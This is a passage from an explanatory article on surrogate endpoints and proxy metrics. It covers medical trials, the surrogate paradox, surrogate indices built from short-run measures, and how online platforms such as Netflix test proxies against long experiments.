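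The surrogate's PE was only 0.45, even though it looks excellent on those numbers. Among patients who seemed fine at six months, 9 of 40 on interferon and 9 of 65 on placebo later lost three lines. The drug may have done further damage that the early test missed, but with so few patients, the difference could also be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for PE ran from −0.30 to 4.35, which is compatible with a useless surrogate or an apparently perfect one. Ten times as many patients with the same results would have narrowed the interval to between 0.22 and 0.75.

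PE isn't really a proportion either, since it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. In data from two large ovarian cancer trials it was 1.34, because adjusting for the surrogate reversed the sign of the treatment effect. Buyse and Molenberghs traced the problem to PE's mixing of two quantities, ρ and RE, and recommended reporting them separately. For continuous measures in standard units, PE equals ρ/RE, where ρ is the correlation between surrogate and outcome among people in the same arm, and RE, the *relative effect*, is the treatment's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the surrogate. A noisy questionnaire lowers ρ, and with it PE, even when the treatment moves both measures by the same amount.

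### Comparing effects across trials

A single trial gives only one pair of effects, one on the surrogate and one on the outcome. Using their ratio to predict the next treatment's effect assumes that every treatment will have the same ratio. Buyse and colleagues therefore turned in 2000 to sets of trials, an approach known as *meta-analytic*. For each trial *i*, they estimated the effect on the surrogate, α*ᵢ*, and the effect on the outcome, β*ᵢ*, and then asked two things:

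- *Individual-level association*: do patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes? The measure is the squared correlation between the two among patients, after removing differences between trials and arms.
- *Trial-level association*: do treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome? In its simplest form, the measure is the squared correlation between α*ᵢ* and β*ᵢ*.

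Both measures run from 0 to 1. In four ovarian cancer trials with 1,194 patients, the surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed and the outcome was survival. The individual-level measure was about 0.89 and the trial-level measure about 0.94. Some of this agreement was automatic, because a death from the disease also counted as progression. Using the surrogate also saved little time, since most patients died within a year of progression.

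The eye disease trial did worse, with 0.48 at the individual level and 0.69 across its 36 centres. Buyse and colleagues concluded that sight at six months was not a reliable surrogate for sight at twelve, even though doctors measured it the same way both times. An early wave of a well-being questionnaire could likewise be an unreliable surrogate for a later one, so it would need testing like any other surrogate.

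A surrogate can predict how individual patients will fare without predicting which treatment works better. *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) describes a set of trials in which patients whose tumours shrank lived much longer, but treatments that shrank more tumours didn't reliably extend survival by more. A regulator therefore couldn't use shrinkage to choose between drugs, even though a doctor could use it to judge a patient's prospects. The platform in the first section would be in the regulator's position. It might find that users who rate posts as "worth your time" are happier three months later, but to choose a feed it needs to know whether feeds that raise those ratings also raise well-being.

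For early colorectal cancer, the surrogate was the time patients lived without the disease returning. Across ten trials with 10,255 patients, treatments' effects on this surrogate had a correlation of 0.94 with their effects on survival. Buyse and colleagues used these data to calculate a *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict a survival benefit. The threshold was a 7% reduction in the rate of recurrence or death. To allow for chance in a new trial, the whole confidence interval for the reduction would have to be above 7%.

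The result was less stable in advanced disease. Across ten trials, the correlation between effects on progression and effects on survival was 0.99, but removing one trial of 150 patients lowered it to 0.74 and raised the threshold from a 14% reduction to a 23% reduction. Learning the relationship well requires many trials whose effects differ, which are expensive, and the Challenge's five rankers would provide only five noisy data points.

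Past trials also can't establish whether a relationship learned in one setting holds in another, a problem called *transport*. Buyse and colleagues used trials of conventional chemotherapy, and they warned that the relationship might not hold for newer antibody drugs, which work differently. Similarly, if a company tested its surrogate on small changes to a ranking formula and then replaced the formula with a language model, it couldn't be sure the surrogate still worked.

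### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that a treatment can lower an outcome even when it raises a surrogate and the surrogate raises the outcome. They called this the *surrogate paradox* and found that it could happen even with surrogates that met several of the formal criteria then in use.

A simple model shows how. For each person, let *s* be the treatment's effect on the proxy, *b* the amount by which one more unit of the proxy raises that person's outcome, and *d* any effect of the treatment that bypasses the proxy. The effect on that person's outcome is *d* + *bs*. Averaging over everyone gives

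average effect = mean(*d*) + mean(*b*) × mean(*s*) + cov(*b*, *s*),

where the covariance, cov(*b*, *s*), is negative if the treatment raises the proxy most for the people who gain least from it. People who rely on a proxy usually look only at the middle term. Even if both of its parts are positive, the total can be negative.

In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways the paradox can arise. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents them as questions to ask about any surrogate.

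The treatment might harm people directly, which would make *d* negative. Confounding might also explain the link between proxy and outcome. Nobody observes *b*, so analysts often infer it from the correlation between proxy and outcome. For example, people with more free time may watch more videos and also be happier, so watch time would correlate with well-being even if each extra hour made people slightly worse off.

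It also matters whether the treatment moves the proxy for the same people whose outcomes depend on it. Imagine a tutoring app that uses exercises completed per day as a proxy for a later exam score. A redesign puts off most learners, who do one exercise fewer a day, which lowers their exam scores by a point. Advanced learners like it and do six more, but they already know the material, so each extra exercise adds only a tenth of a point.

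| | 80% of learners | 20% of learners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in exercises | −1 | +6 | +0.4 |
| Exam points per extra exercise | 1 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Change in exam score | −1 | +0.6 | −0.68 |

Exercises go up by 0.4 on average and exam scores go down by 0.68 points, although an extra exercise helps every learner and the redesign has no other effect. The middle term of the formula is 0.82 × 0.4, or about +0.33, and the covariance is about −1.01. An experiment that got everyone to do one more exercise would raise scores by 0.82 points, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. Splitting the results by type of learner would reveal it, but only if the company had recorded the right distinction. Bibaut and colleagues describe a similar pattern for streaming services, where engagement could rise among loyal subscribers and fall among those about to leave.

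*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. First, higher surrogate values must go with better outcomes. Second, the surrogate must be at least as likely to exceed any given level with the treatment as without it, which is stricter than raising its average. Third, among people with the same surrogate value, those who had the treatment must do at least as well as those who didn't. If all three hold, the treatment shifts people toward surrogate values with better outcomes and does no harm at any given value, so outcomes can't get worse overall. Researchers can check the second condition in a short trial, but checking the third requires outcomes under the new treatment, which they don't have yet. They have to assume it holds, based on experience with similar treatments.

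### Approving drugs before the outcome is known

Regulators do make that assumption for some serious diseases. Under the FDA's *accelerated approval* pathway, a company can sell a drug for an unmet medical need if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit, as Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) explain in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*. The FDA used the pathway in December 2026 for neladalkib, a lung cancer drug, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA grants an accelerated approval to neladalkib for ALK+ NSCLC* (2026).

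Liu and colleagues followed 46 cancer drug approvals from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years. Confirmatory trials found a clinical benefit in 43% of cases and no improvement in survival or quality of life in 41%. The remaining 15% had no results yet. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025) looked at survival alone for 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020. It found evidence of longer survival for 27 and no such evidence for 30. The effect on survival was unknown for the other 33. The share of these drugs that extend life is therefore between 30% and 67%, depending on the unknown cases. Some of the others may still improve patients' quality of life.

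Tumour shrinkage alone has been a poor guide. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) counts 31 US cancer approvals withdrawn by August 2025. For 23 of them, the original evidence came from trials without a control group. Tumours shrank in 32% of patients on average in those trials, and in 66% in one of them. The 23 approvals lasted five years on average, and one lasted ten.

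The argument for accepting such errors is that waiting also harms patients. If a drug that improves the surrogate has probability *p* of working, a working drug brings patients a benefit *B* during the years a full trial would take, and a useless one does them harm *H*, then early approval is worthwhile on average when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*. When *p* is near one half, *B* only has to exceed *H*. That is plausible for people with advanced cancer and no good treatment left, many of whom would die before the trial ended.

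It was much less plausible for the patients in CAST, who had few or no symptoms from their extra beats. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports that 95% of those on placebo were alive after a year, compared with 90% of those on the drugs. Even a perfect drug could have saved only 5 in 100 that year, and these drugs killed about that many. A feed designed for well-being is usually closer to CAST in this respect, because most users are doing reasonably well and few will come to serious harm while the company waits three months for a survey.

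Surrogates also affect which treatments companies develop. Bibaut and colleagues cite Budish and colleagues (2015), who found that cancer researchers favoured projects they could evaluate on short-run outcomes. If regulators accepted only survival as an outcome, companies might neglect treatments for early disease, where survival trials take longest. Better surrogates could correct some of that bias, though bad ones would draw money toward drugs that improve only the surrogate.

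Early approval works as a temporary measure only if someone later checks the outcome and acts on the result. The American Association for Cancer Research's account of Liu and colleagues' study, *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), reports that the time to withdraw a drug without clinical benefit fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. But of 67 US drugs still awaiting confirmation in the 2026 comparison, 18 had passed their deadline. Of the 46 approvals Liu and colleagues studied, the FDA had converted 63% to regular ones, though only 43% had shown a clinical benefit. Of the 48 conversions they examined, 29 again relied on surrogate measures.

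## How can short-run measures be combined to predict a long-run effect?

Medical trials have mostly relied on one surrogate at a time, such as a count of extra heartbeats or the size of a tumour. An online company records hundreds of things about each user within days, and probably none of them alone accounts for a feed's whole effect on well-being. A surrogate index combines many of these measures into one forecast. Athey, Chetty and colleagues set out the method in *The Surrogate Index* (2025), which they first circulated in 2019.

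### How the index works

As before, *Z* is the treatment, *S* the short-run measures and *T* the long-run outcome. *X* stands for facts about people that predate the treatment, such as their age or their answers to a baseline survey. The method needs two datasets. A new experiment supplies *X*, *Z* and *S*, but it has not run long enough to supply *T*. An older dataset supplies *X*, *S* and *T*, and it needn't include any record of a treatment. The analyst then takes three steps:

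1. Fit a model on the older data that predicts *T* from *S* and *X*. The prediction, μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*T* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*], is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the control arm's average from the treated arm's.

In a simple randomized trial, the estimated long-run effect is therefore

effect = mean of μ(*S*, *X*) in the treated arm − mean of μ(*S*, *X*) in the control arm.

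If the model is linear, the predicted long-run effect is the sum of the treatment's effects on the short-run measures, with each effect multiplied by its measure's weight in the regression.

The estimate equals the true average effect under three assumptions:

- *Randomized treatment.* Chance decides who gets the treatment, at least among people with the same *X*.
- *Surrogacy.* Among people with the same *S* and *X*, knowing who had the treatment adds nothing to the prediction of *T*. This is Prentice's fourth criterion, applied to a whole set of measures.
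- *Comparability.* People with the same *S* and *X* have the same distribution of outcomes in both datasets. The older data must also include people like those in the experiment.

Surrogacy lets the analyst ignore the treatment, *Z*, when predicting the outcome, *T*, and comparability lets the analyst use a model fitted to the old data in place of one fitted to the new data. The analyst can't tell from the two datasets whether either assumption holds, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the outcome.

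Suppose the video company asks users after a week whether they are sleeping well, and after three months whether they are satisfied with their lives. In its old data, 60% of good sleepers were later satisfied, compared with 40% of the others. A new feed raises the share of good sleepers from 50% to 60%. The index predicts that 50% of the control arm will be satisfied (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) and 52% of the treated arm (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so the predicted effect is an increase of 2 percentage points.

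Suppose the feed also shows fewer posts from friends, which lowers satisfaction by 3 percentage points however well people sleep. The true effect is then −0.01, but the company would still launch the feed and make its users slightly worse off. A larger experiment would only make the company more confident in the wrong prediction.

Athey and colleagues show how to bound this kind of error. If comparability holds and the two arms differ by at most *c* among people with the same short-run measures, the true effect lies within *c* of the prediction. Here the company can trust that the effect is positive only if it has good reason to think the feed's other effects total less than 0.02.

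Failures of comparability can cause smaller errors. If the new users are all 5 percentage points less likely to be satisfied than old users who slept equally well, the difference cancels when the company subtracts one arm from the other. If good sleep raises their chance of being satisfied by only 10 points instead of 20, the effect through sleep is 1 point rather than 2. That error shrinks along with the feed's effect on sleep, whereas the harm from losing friends' posts doesn't depend on whether sleep changes.

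Using more measures makes surrogacy more plausible, because each one may capture a path to the long-run outcome that the others miss. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that learned from informative adverts that people who click are likely to buy. A clickbait advert gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so an index built on clicks alone would overestimate the advert's effect on sales. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would probably reduce the error.

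### Nine years of job training in California

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a programme that helped Californians on welfare find work in the 1980s. The research organization MDRC had randomly assigned people to the programme or a control group, and employment records covered them for nine years (36 quarters). In Riverside County, where 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 in the control group, GAIN raised the average employment rate over that period by 6.4 percentage points.

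The researchers then treated Riverside's long-run outcomes as unknown and fitted an index on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without using data on who had been in the programme. The short-run measures were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters.

| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Index prediction for all 36 quarters (points) |
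|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. A forecast that assumed the effect so far would last would have been off by 5.3 points, because the programme's early gains faded. The index was also more precise, with a standard error of 0.6 points compared with 1.2 for the nine-year measurement, because it leaves out variation in later employment that can't be predicted from early records. But this standard error is calculated as if the assumptions hold, so it doesn't include the risk that they are wrong.

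The target was easier to predict than a survey outcome would be, because the first six quarters are part of the 36-quarter average and account for about 30% of the total effect. Early clicks aren't part of a well-being score. An analyst in the programme's second year also wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough, and one who stopped at three would have predicted an effect a third too small. As a partial check, Athey and colleagues suggest testing whether the earliest measures can predict intermediate results that have already come in.

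Because they had the full records, they could test the assumptions. With two quarters of data, people in the programme went on to work 3.4 points more than people in the control group with the same short-run records, so surrogacy failed. With six quarters, the gap was 0.4 points and not significant. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) used GAIN to estimate how much different people benefited from the programme, and its errors also shrank as the number of quarters rose from 2 to 12.

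The comparability assumption failed even with six quarters of data. The later employment rate in Riverside was 1.1 percentage points lower than among people elsewhere with the same records, a difference too large to be due to chance. The prediction may still have been accurate because such a gap cancels out of the estimated effect if it is the same for everyone.

The result depended mostly on the surrogacy assumption. When Athey and colleagues dropped it, kept comparability and otherwise used only the fact that a person is either employed or not, the six-quarter data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 percentage points.

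### Training a policy on the index

Training a system takes more than estimating the effect of one programme, because the system has to choose an action for each user. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) worked on this problem with *The Boston Globe*, which wanted to decide which digital subscribers to offer a discount. In August 2018 they cut the price for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. They chose these subscribers at random, but gave higher chances to those who seemed likely to cancel.

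The index predicted long-run revenue from what subscribers paid and read in the first six months. Yang and colleagues then trained a policy to give each subscriber whichever option had the higher predicted revenue, based on data the newspaper had about that person beforehand. After 18 months, they trained another policy on the actual revenue and used the experiment's records to estimate how much each policy would have earned.

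The policy trained on the index earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers. Policies trained to maximize revenue over the first one to six months did no detectably better than offering no discounts. An index built on only one month of data also failed to beat that baseline, probably because the discount lasted eight weeks and nobody had yet reacted to the price going back up.

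This is the closest of these tests to training an AI system on a slow outcome, and the result is encouraging, partly because choosing the right option requires a less accurate index than estimating an effect does. If a discount is worth $40 and the index predicts $10, the policy still makes the right choice. Yang and colleagues show that the policy loses money only where the index ranks the options wrongly. A feed, though, chooses among thousands of videos whose effects barely differ, so even a small bias in the index could change their ranking. Each wrong choice would do little harm, but the harm could add up over months if the bias kept favoring the same kind of video.

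The test also does not rule out a shortfall of $24 over 18 months, which is large compared with the $40 per subscriber that the index predicted the policy would gain over three years. Yang and colleagues estimate that this experiment and a later one brought a total benefit of $4–5 million, but they also projected that figure from the index.

### When a hidden cause drives both measures

Randomizing a feed shows how it changes the short-run measures. The index's estimate of how those changes affect the outcome comes from older, non-randomized data, so any confounding between *S* and *T* in those data distorts the index.

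Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, gives a compact example. Let *U* be the hidden factor, such as free time, and let *Z* be 1 for people with the treatment and 0 for everyone else. Suppose that

*S* = *Z* + *U* and *T* = *S* + *U*.

Suppose a long-run outcome *T* equals *S* + *U*, where *S* is a short-run measure and *U* is another factor that affects both. Without treatment, *S* equals *U*. The treatment raises *S* by 1 and affects *T* only through *S*, so it raises *T* by 1. But in old data where nobody had the treatment, *T* equals 2*S*, so an index fitted there would predict a gain of 2. The sign can also be wrong. If *S* is harmful, with *T* = −0.5*S* + *U*, then *T* will equal 0.5*S* in the old data, and the index will predict a gain of 0.5 from a treatment that causes a loss of 0.5.

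*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities broadly agreed that indices learned from ordinary user data will be biased. The paper cites a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, in which a range of methods based on non-experimental data often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

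### Repairs that use other experiments or other data

A company that has run many long experiments can compare experiments instead of users. Bibaut and colleagues treat each past experiment as a random change to the short-run measures. Free time is the same on average in both arms of each experiment, so if experiments that raised *S* by 1 also raised *T* by 1, the company can estimate that each one-unit increase in *S* raises *T* by 1.

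In small experiments, though, users in one arm will have slightly more free time by chance, which raises both *S* and *T* in that arm and reintroduces the confounding. Adding more small experiments doesn't remove this bias. Bibaut and colleagues therefore split each experiment's users in half and compare the effect on *S* in one half with the effect on *T* in the other. Chance differences in the two halves are unrelated, so they average out across experiments.

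In its basic form, the method still assumes that treatments affect the outcome only through *S*, and that the hidden factor adds to the outcome without changing what *S* does. The main drawback is that someone has to have measured the long-run outcome in many varied experiments. The workshop's participants preferred indices learned this way, but Sigerson and colleagues note that few platforms have enough long experiments. If the outcome is measured by survey, there will probably be fewer still.

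Other methods combine a short experiment with long-run records of people who chose whether to take the treatment. Both datasets contain the short-run measures, so an analyst can estimate how much self-selection distorts the effect on those measures and use this to correct the long-run comparison. The correction works only if the same hidden differences between people distort both the short-run and long-run comparisons. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) points out that these methods also need a record of the treatment in both datasets. They therefore can't be used for a new feed, because nobody has used it for three months yet.

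Hung and Chen's own method works when the older data contain no record of the treatment. It uses two imperfect measures of the hidden factor. In a job-training study where the hidden factor is ability or motivation, one measure could be a test score from before the training, which neither the training nor early employment can have affected. This score would be available in both datasets. The other could be a survey about confidence in job hunting, which only the older data need to include. The survey answers must be unrelated to later earnings once the analyst accounts for the hidden factor, early employment and background.

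Adjusting for the test score alone would remove only part of the confounding, because the score is a noisy measure of ability. The confidence survey's errors are unrelated to the test score's, so the analyst can use the survey to work out how much weight to give the score. In Chen's example, if the score equals *U* plus noise, the correct prediction of *T* is *S* plus the score. The score has the same average in both arms of a randomized trial, so the predicted effect is 1, the correct value.

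Hung and Chen tried this on data from Job Corps, a US training programme for young people, and their estimates came close to the experimental results in cases where the ordinary index was biased. But their method, like the ordinary index, assumes that no effect bypasses *S*, and suitable measures may be hard to find. For the video company, weekly working hours might serve as the advance measure of free time. Time spent on another app also reflects free time, but it wouldn't qualify as the other measure if that app also affects well-being.

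### Many noisy measures

Noise in the short-run measures biases the index toward zero. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, assume that a hidden state, such as how satisfied a customer is, carries the whole effect, and that clicks, visits and purchases are each noisy readings of it. If *k* measures are equally noisy and their errors are unrelated, the index recovers a share of the true effect equal to

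*k*σ*ₛ*² / (*k*σ*ₛ*² + σ*ₑ*²),

where σ*ₛ*² is the variance of the hidden state and σ*ₑ*² is the variance of the noise in each measure. When the two variances are equal, one measure recovers half the effect, four recover 80%, and 19 recover 95%.

Ordinary regression tends to give unstable weights when dozens of measures overlap. Lal and colleagues recommend *ridge regression*, which penalizes large weights. The penalty pulls the estimate a little closer to zero but makes it less erratic. In their simulations with several hidden states, ridge regression did clearly better than the common practice of keeping only the ten measures with the largest weights.

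They also applied it to GAIN, with employment in the ninth year as the target. The ridge index improved when they added earnings and welfare records, and when they extended the data from 16 quarters to 32. Predicting the ninth year from eight years of data saves little time, so this is better evidence for using more measures than for getting answers early.

The extra measures have to cover whatever the treatment changes. Fifty ways of counting clicks may measure a user's interest very well but miss the treatment's effect on sleep. Lal and colleagues also assume that no hidden factor affects both the state and the outcome, so their method doesn't correct for confounding.

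### Treatments that never stop

GAIN's training and the *Globe*'s discount both ended, but a company that launches a new feed usually leaves it running. An index fitted on people who never had the feed can predict only what would happen to users, given their current state, if the feed stopped affecting them.

Suppose a feed adds 1 point to some habit every week, and 80% of the effect so far carries over to the next week. After two weeks the effect is 1.8 points. If the company then switched the feed off, the effect would fade to about 0.2 points by week 12. The ordinary index would predict this 0.2 even if the feed stays on, when the effect in week 12 is about 4.7 points.

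In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) predict long-run effects one step at a time. For each arm of the experiment, they fit a model that predicts later short-run measures from earlier ones while the treatment continues. They then feed the predictions back into the model and repeat until they reach the date they want.

They tested the method on two experiments at WeChat, a Chinese messaging and social media app. In one, 1.3 million users either did or didn't get shortcuts to recently used mini-programs in the search box, and the outcome was how many days a week they searched. From the first two weeks of data, the method predicted an effect of 1.347 in week 7, when the true figure was 1.278. Across both experiments, it had 59.8% less bias than two simpler forecasts. But in the search-box experiment, with three or four weeks of data, it had a larger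 mean squared error, which also counts random scatter, than assuming that the average effect so far would continue.

The method assumes that the rules linking one period to the next stay the same. Two weeks of data can't show whether users will tire of a feature in the third month, or whether creators will change what they post. Sigerson and colleagues still list persistent treatments as an open problem. The method also needs repeated measurements of the outcome during the experiment, so a company interested in well-being would have to replace its quarterly questionnaire with short, frequent ones.

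### When few people answer the survey

A surrogate index looks especially attractive when the outcome is measured by a survey. In the sleep example, detecting a 2-point effect on satisfaction directly takes about 9,800 completed questionnaires per arm, by the sample-size formula in the first section. The company could instead build the index from 1,000 old questionnaires. If half came from good sleepers, the estimated 20-point gap in satisfaction would have a margin of error of about 6 points, which adds about 0.6 points of uncertainty to the predicted effect. The company would then need to ask users in the new trial only the short sleep question.

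Checking the index uses up most of that saving. The company would need to find out whether people who sleep equally well are equally satisfied on both feeds, and a hidden loss of 2 points would cancel the benefit. Detecting that loss takes about 9,400 questionnaires per arm, nearly as many as measuring the whole effect.

With less data, a serious failure can go unnoticed. Chen took a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, hid part of the purchase data at random and used an index to fill it in. The index was off by about 25%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A test designed to catch such failures detected the problem in only 11% of the random draws. Chen recommends using the known outcomes to correct the predictions and keeping the index as a secondary check.

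Survey respondents aren't a random sample either, because people choose whether to answer. If satisfied users answer more often, the index will be too high for everyone. This is harmless if the excess is the same for good and bad sleepers, but not if sleep matters more, or less, to people who answer than to people who don't. A questionnaire shown only inside the app would also miss anyone who had left because of the new feed.

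Using early survey answers to predict later ones adds another source of confounding. Some people give high ratings to almost everything, so early and later answers will be correlated even if they measure unrelated things. The index would then overstate how much a better early rating improves the long-run outcome.

An index may also predict how individuals will fare without predicting a treatment's effect, as with tumour shrinkage in colorectal cancer. An index that includes a baseline survey can predict later scores well just by picking up lasting differences between people. Those differences are the same on average in both arms of a trial, so they add nothing to the estimated effect.

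A company can justify the cost of checking an index if it can reuse it for many later changes. Athey and colleagues propose a public library of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies, with GAIN's six quarters of employment data as an early entry. Adding an index for well-being would require several trials that varied the feed, recorded the short-run measures and surveyed enough people months later.

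## How are proxies tested against long experiments, and how have they fared?

A surrogate index works only if short-run measures predict the outcome in the same way across arms and experiments, an assumption that *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) calls invariance. A company can test this by checking whether changes that raised the proxy also raised the slow outcome in old experiments that ran long enough to measure it.

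Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, although a typical one lasts between three days and three months.

### How noise can look like a relationship

A company can test a proxy by plotting each past experiment as a point, with its effect on the proxy along one axis and its effect on the outcome along the other, and fitting a line. Medical researchers compare effects across trials in much the same way. But the company only has estimates of these effects, and in online experiments the true effects are often small compared with the errors. Chance differences between the arms, such as users in one arm having slightly more free time, then push both measures in the same direction. Over many experiments, this can make the line slope even if the true effects are unrelated.

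Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating the problem by randomly reshuffling which users count as treated. These placebo experiments have no true effects, but the plot will still show a strong relationship between any two measures that are correlated among users.

Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, work out the size of this error. Let α and β be an experiment's true effects on the proxy *S* and the outcome *T*. With *n* people in each arm, the fitted slope approaches

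slope = [cov(α, β) + (2/*n*) cov(*S*, *T*)] / [var(α) + (2/*n*) var(*S*)].

The terms with α and β describe how true effects vary between experiments, while those with *S* and *T* describe how people in the same arm differ from one another. Only larger experiments shrink the *S* and *T* terms, so a company that keeps adding small experiments will become increasingly certain of the wrong slope.

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, give a deliberately exaggerated example with 1,500 simulated experiments. The true effects on each measure have a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.2, so the true slope is 0.2. The noise has a variance of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.7. The fitted slope is then (0.002 + 0.014) / (0.01 + 0.02), or 0.53. The same formula gives the other rows of this table:

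| Case | True slope | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated experiments | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| Ten times as many people in each | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Placebo experiments with no true effects | none | 0.70 |
| True effects with a correlation of −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.40 |

In the last row, even the sign is wrong. Bibaut and colleagues use clickbait to show how this could happen. People who click more may also buy more, but making headlines more sensational can raise clicks and reduce purchases.

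Real data have the same problem. In a set of 307 A/B tests of a recommender system, Tripuraneni and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind found noise correlations of about 0.6 between many proxies and the long-term outcome. Bibaut and colleagues cut each of 96 comparisons from Netflix down to 15 million users, then to 1 million. The slope was about 50% larger in the smaller samples, so even a million users per experiment were too few to make the noise negligible.

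### Removing the noise

Splitting each experiment's users in half, as described in the previous section, removes the shared noise. In the example above, the calculation becomes 0.002 / 0.01, which is the correct 0.2. But each half gives noisier estimates, and the company needs more than the summary results it usually keeps.

The company can also calculate the noise terms from how strongly the two measures are correlated among its users, then subtract them: (0.016 − 0.014) / (0.03 − 0.02) = 0.2. This requires only summaries of the old experiments and one good estimate of the noise, but it assumes that the noise is similar in all of them. At Netflix, the correction reduced the median bias by about 63%. Bibaut and colleagues measured that bias against their own corrected estimate from the full-sized experiments. The result therefore shows that the method works in smaller samples, but it isn't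 an independent check of the slope.

Neither method makes the slope apply to every kind of change. Workshop participants generally agreed that an index performs well only among experiments of the same class. An index learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading for changes to ranking.

### Testing decisions instead of slopes

A company mostly needs to know which version to launch, and it can directly test how well a proxy helps it choose. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) proposes applying a rule, such as "launch if the proxy rises significantly", to every past experiment and averaging the long-run outcomes of the versions it picks. The company then adopts the rule with the best average. It should pick versions using data from one group of users and score them using data from another. Otherwise, the same chance results that get a version picked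 will also inflate its score.

Backtesting of this kind doesn't require an explanation of why a proxy works, but future experiments still have to resemble past ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues scored each proxy by how often it and the long-term outcome both gave significant results in the same direction, minus how often the two contradicted each other. One proxy gave a significant result in 37% of tests but scored only 0.22 out of 1. Another scored 0.61 but gave a significant result in only 6% of tests. A weighted combination of three proxies scored 0.67 and gave a significant result in 18%. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports that proxies that are more sensitive in the short term tend to be worse at detecting long-term changes.

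The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Tripuraneni and colleagues define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its *estimated* effect and the *true* effect on the outcome:

quality = corr(α, β) / √(1 + noise variance / var(α)).

The noise term dominates in a small experiment but nearly disappears in a large one, so the advantage shifts from sensitive proxies to those that follow the outcome closely as experiments grow.

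If the experiment measures the outcome too, the company can use both. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, recommends basing the decision on a weighted average of the two estimated effects, *a* × proxy + (1 − *a*) × outcome. With the values he uses in his simulations, his formula gives the proxy a weight of about 0.93 with 1,000 people per arm and 0.21 with 10,000. This method could suit a survey trial, where the company has a noisy estimate of the effect on well-being and precise estimates of the effects on behaviour. But the right weight depends on how strongly the true effects on the two measures are correlated, which the company would have to learn from earlier survey trials.

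### Two weeks against two months at Netflix

Netflix has tested how often a two-week forecast leads to the same decision as a two-month measurement. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used tests of personalization algorithms with 1,098 treated arms in total. The outcome was a daily measure averaged over 63 days. The surrogate index predicted that average from the measure's values on the first 14 days, using weights fitted to data from either the same users before the test or a similar test. Such a short-run version of the outcome is called an *autosurrogate*.

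The index and the full measurement led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the arms that qualified for launch on the index, 79% were also significantly positive after 63 days. The index identified 65% of the arms that qualified on the full measurement. No arm that qualified on the index turned out to be significantly negative.

The 95% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always predicting "no detectable effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. About 86.5% of the index's results were not significant, so the index and the 63-day results must have disagreed on at least 7.5% of arms, rather than the 5% that 95% agreement implies.

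Missing a third of the good changes may still be worth it if shorter tests let Netflix try more ideas. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more tests to make up for the missed changes, while a two-week cycle would allow up to four times as many tests. This comparison assumes that the extra tests cost little, that their ideas are just as good and that their gains add up.

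The 63-day average includes the 14 days used to predict it, so the prediction and the outcome were more likely to agree. If a change raised the measure by 1 point for two weeks and then stopped working, the average would still be up by 0.22 points. The average would fall below zero only if the change lowered the measure by more than about 0.29 points, on average, over the other seven weeks. The study is good evidence that Netflix could have made most of these decisions sooner, but it didn't measure effects that appear after six months or a year.

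### When the early result has the wrong sign

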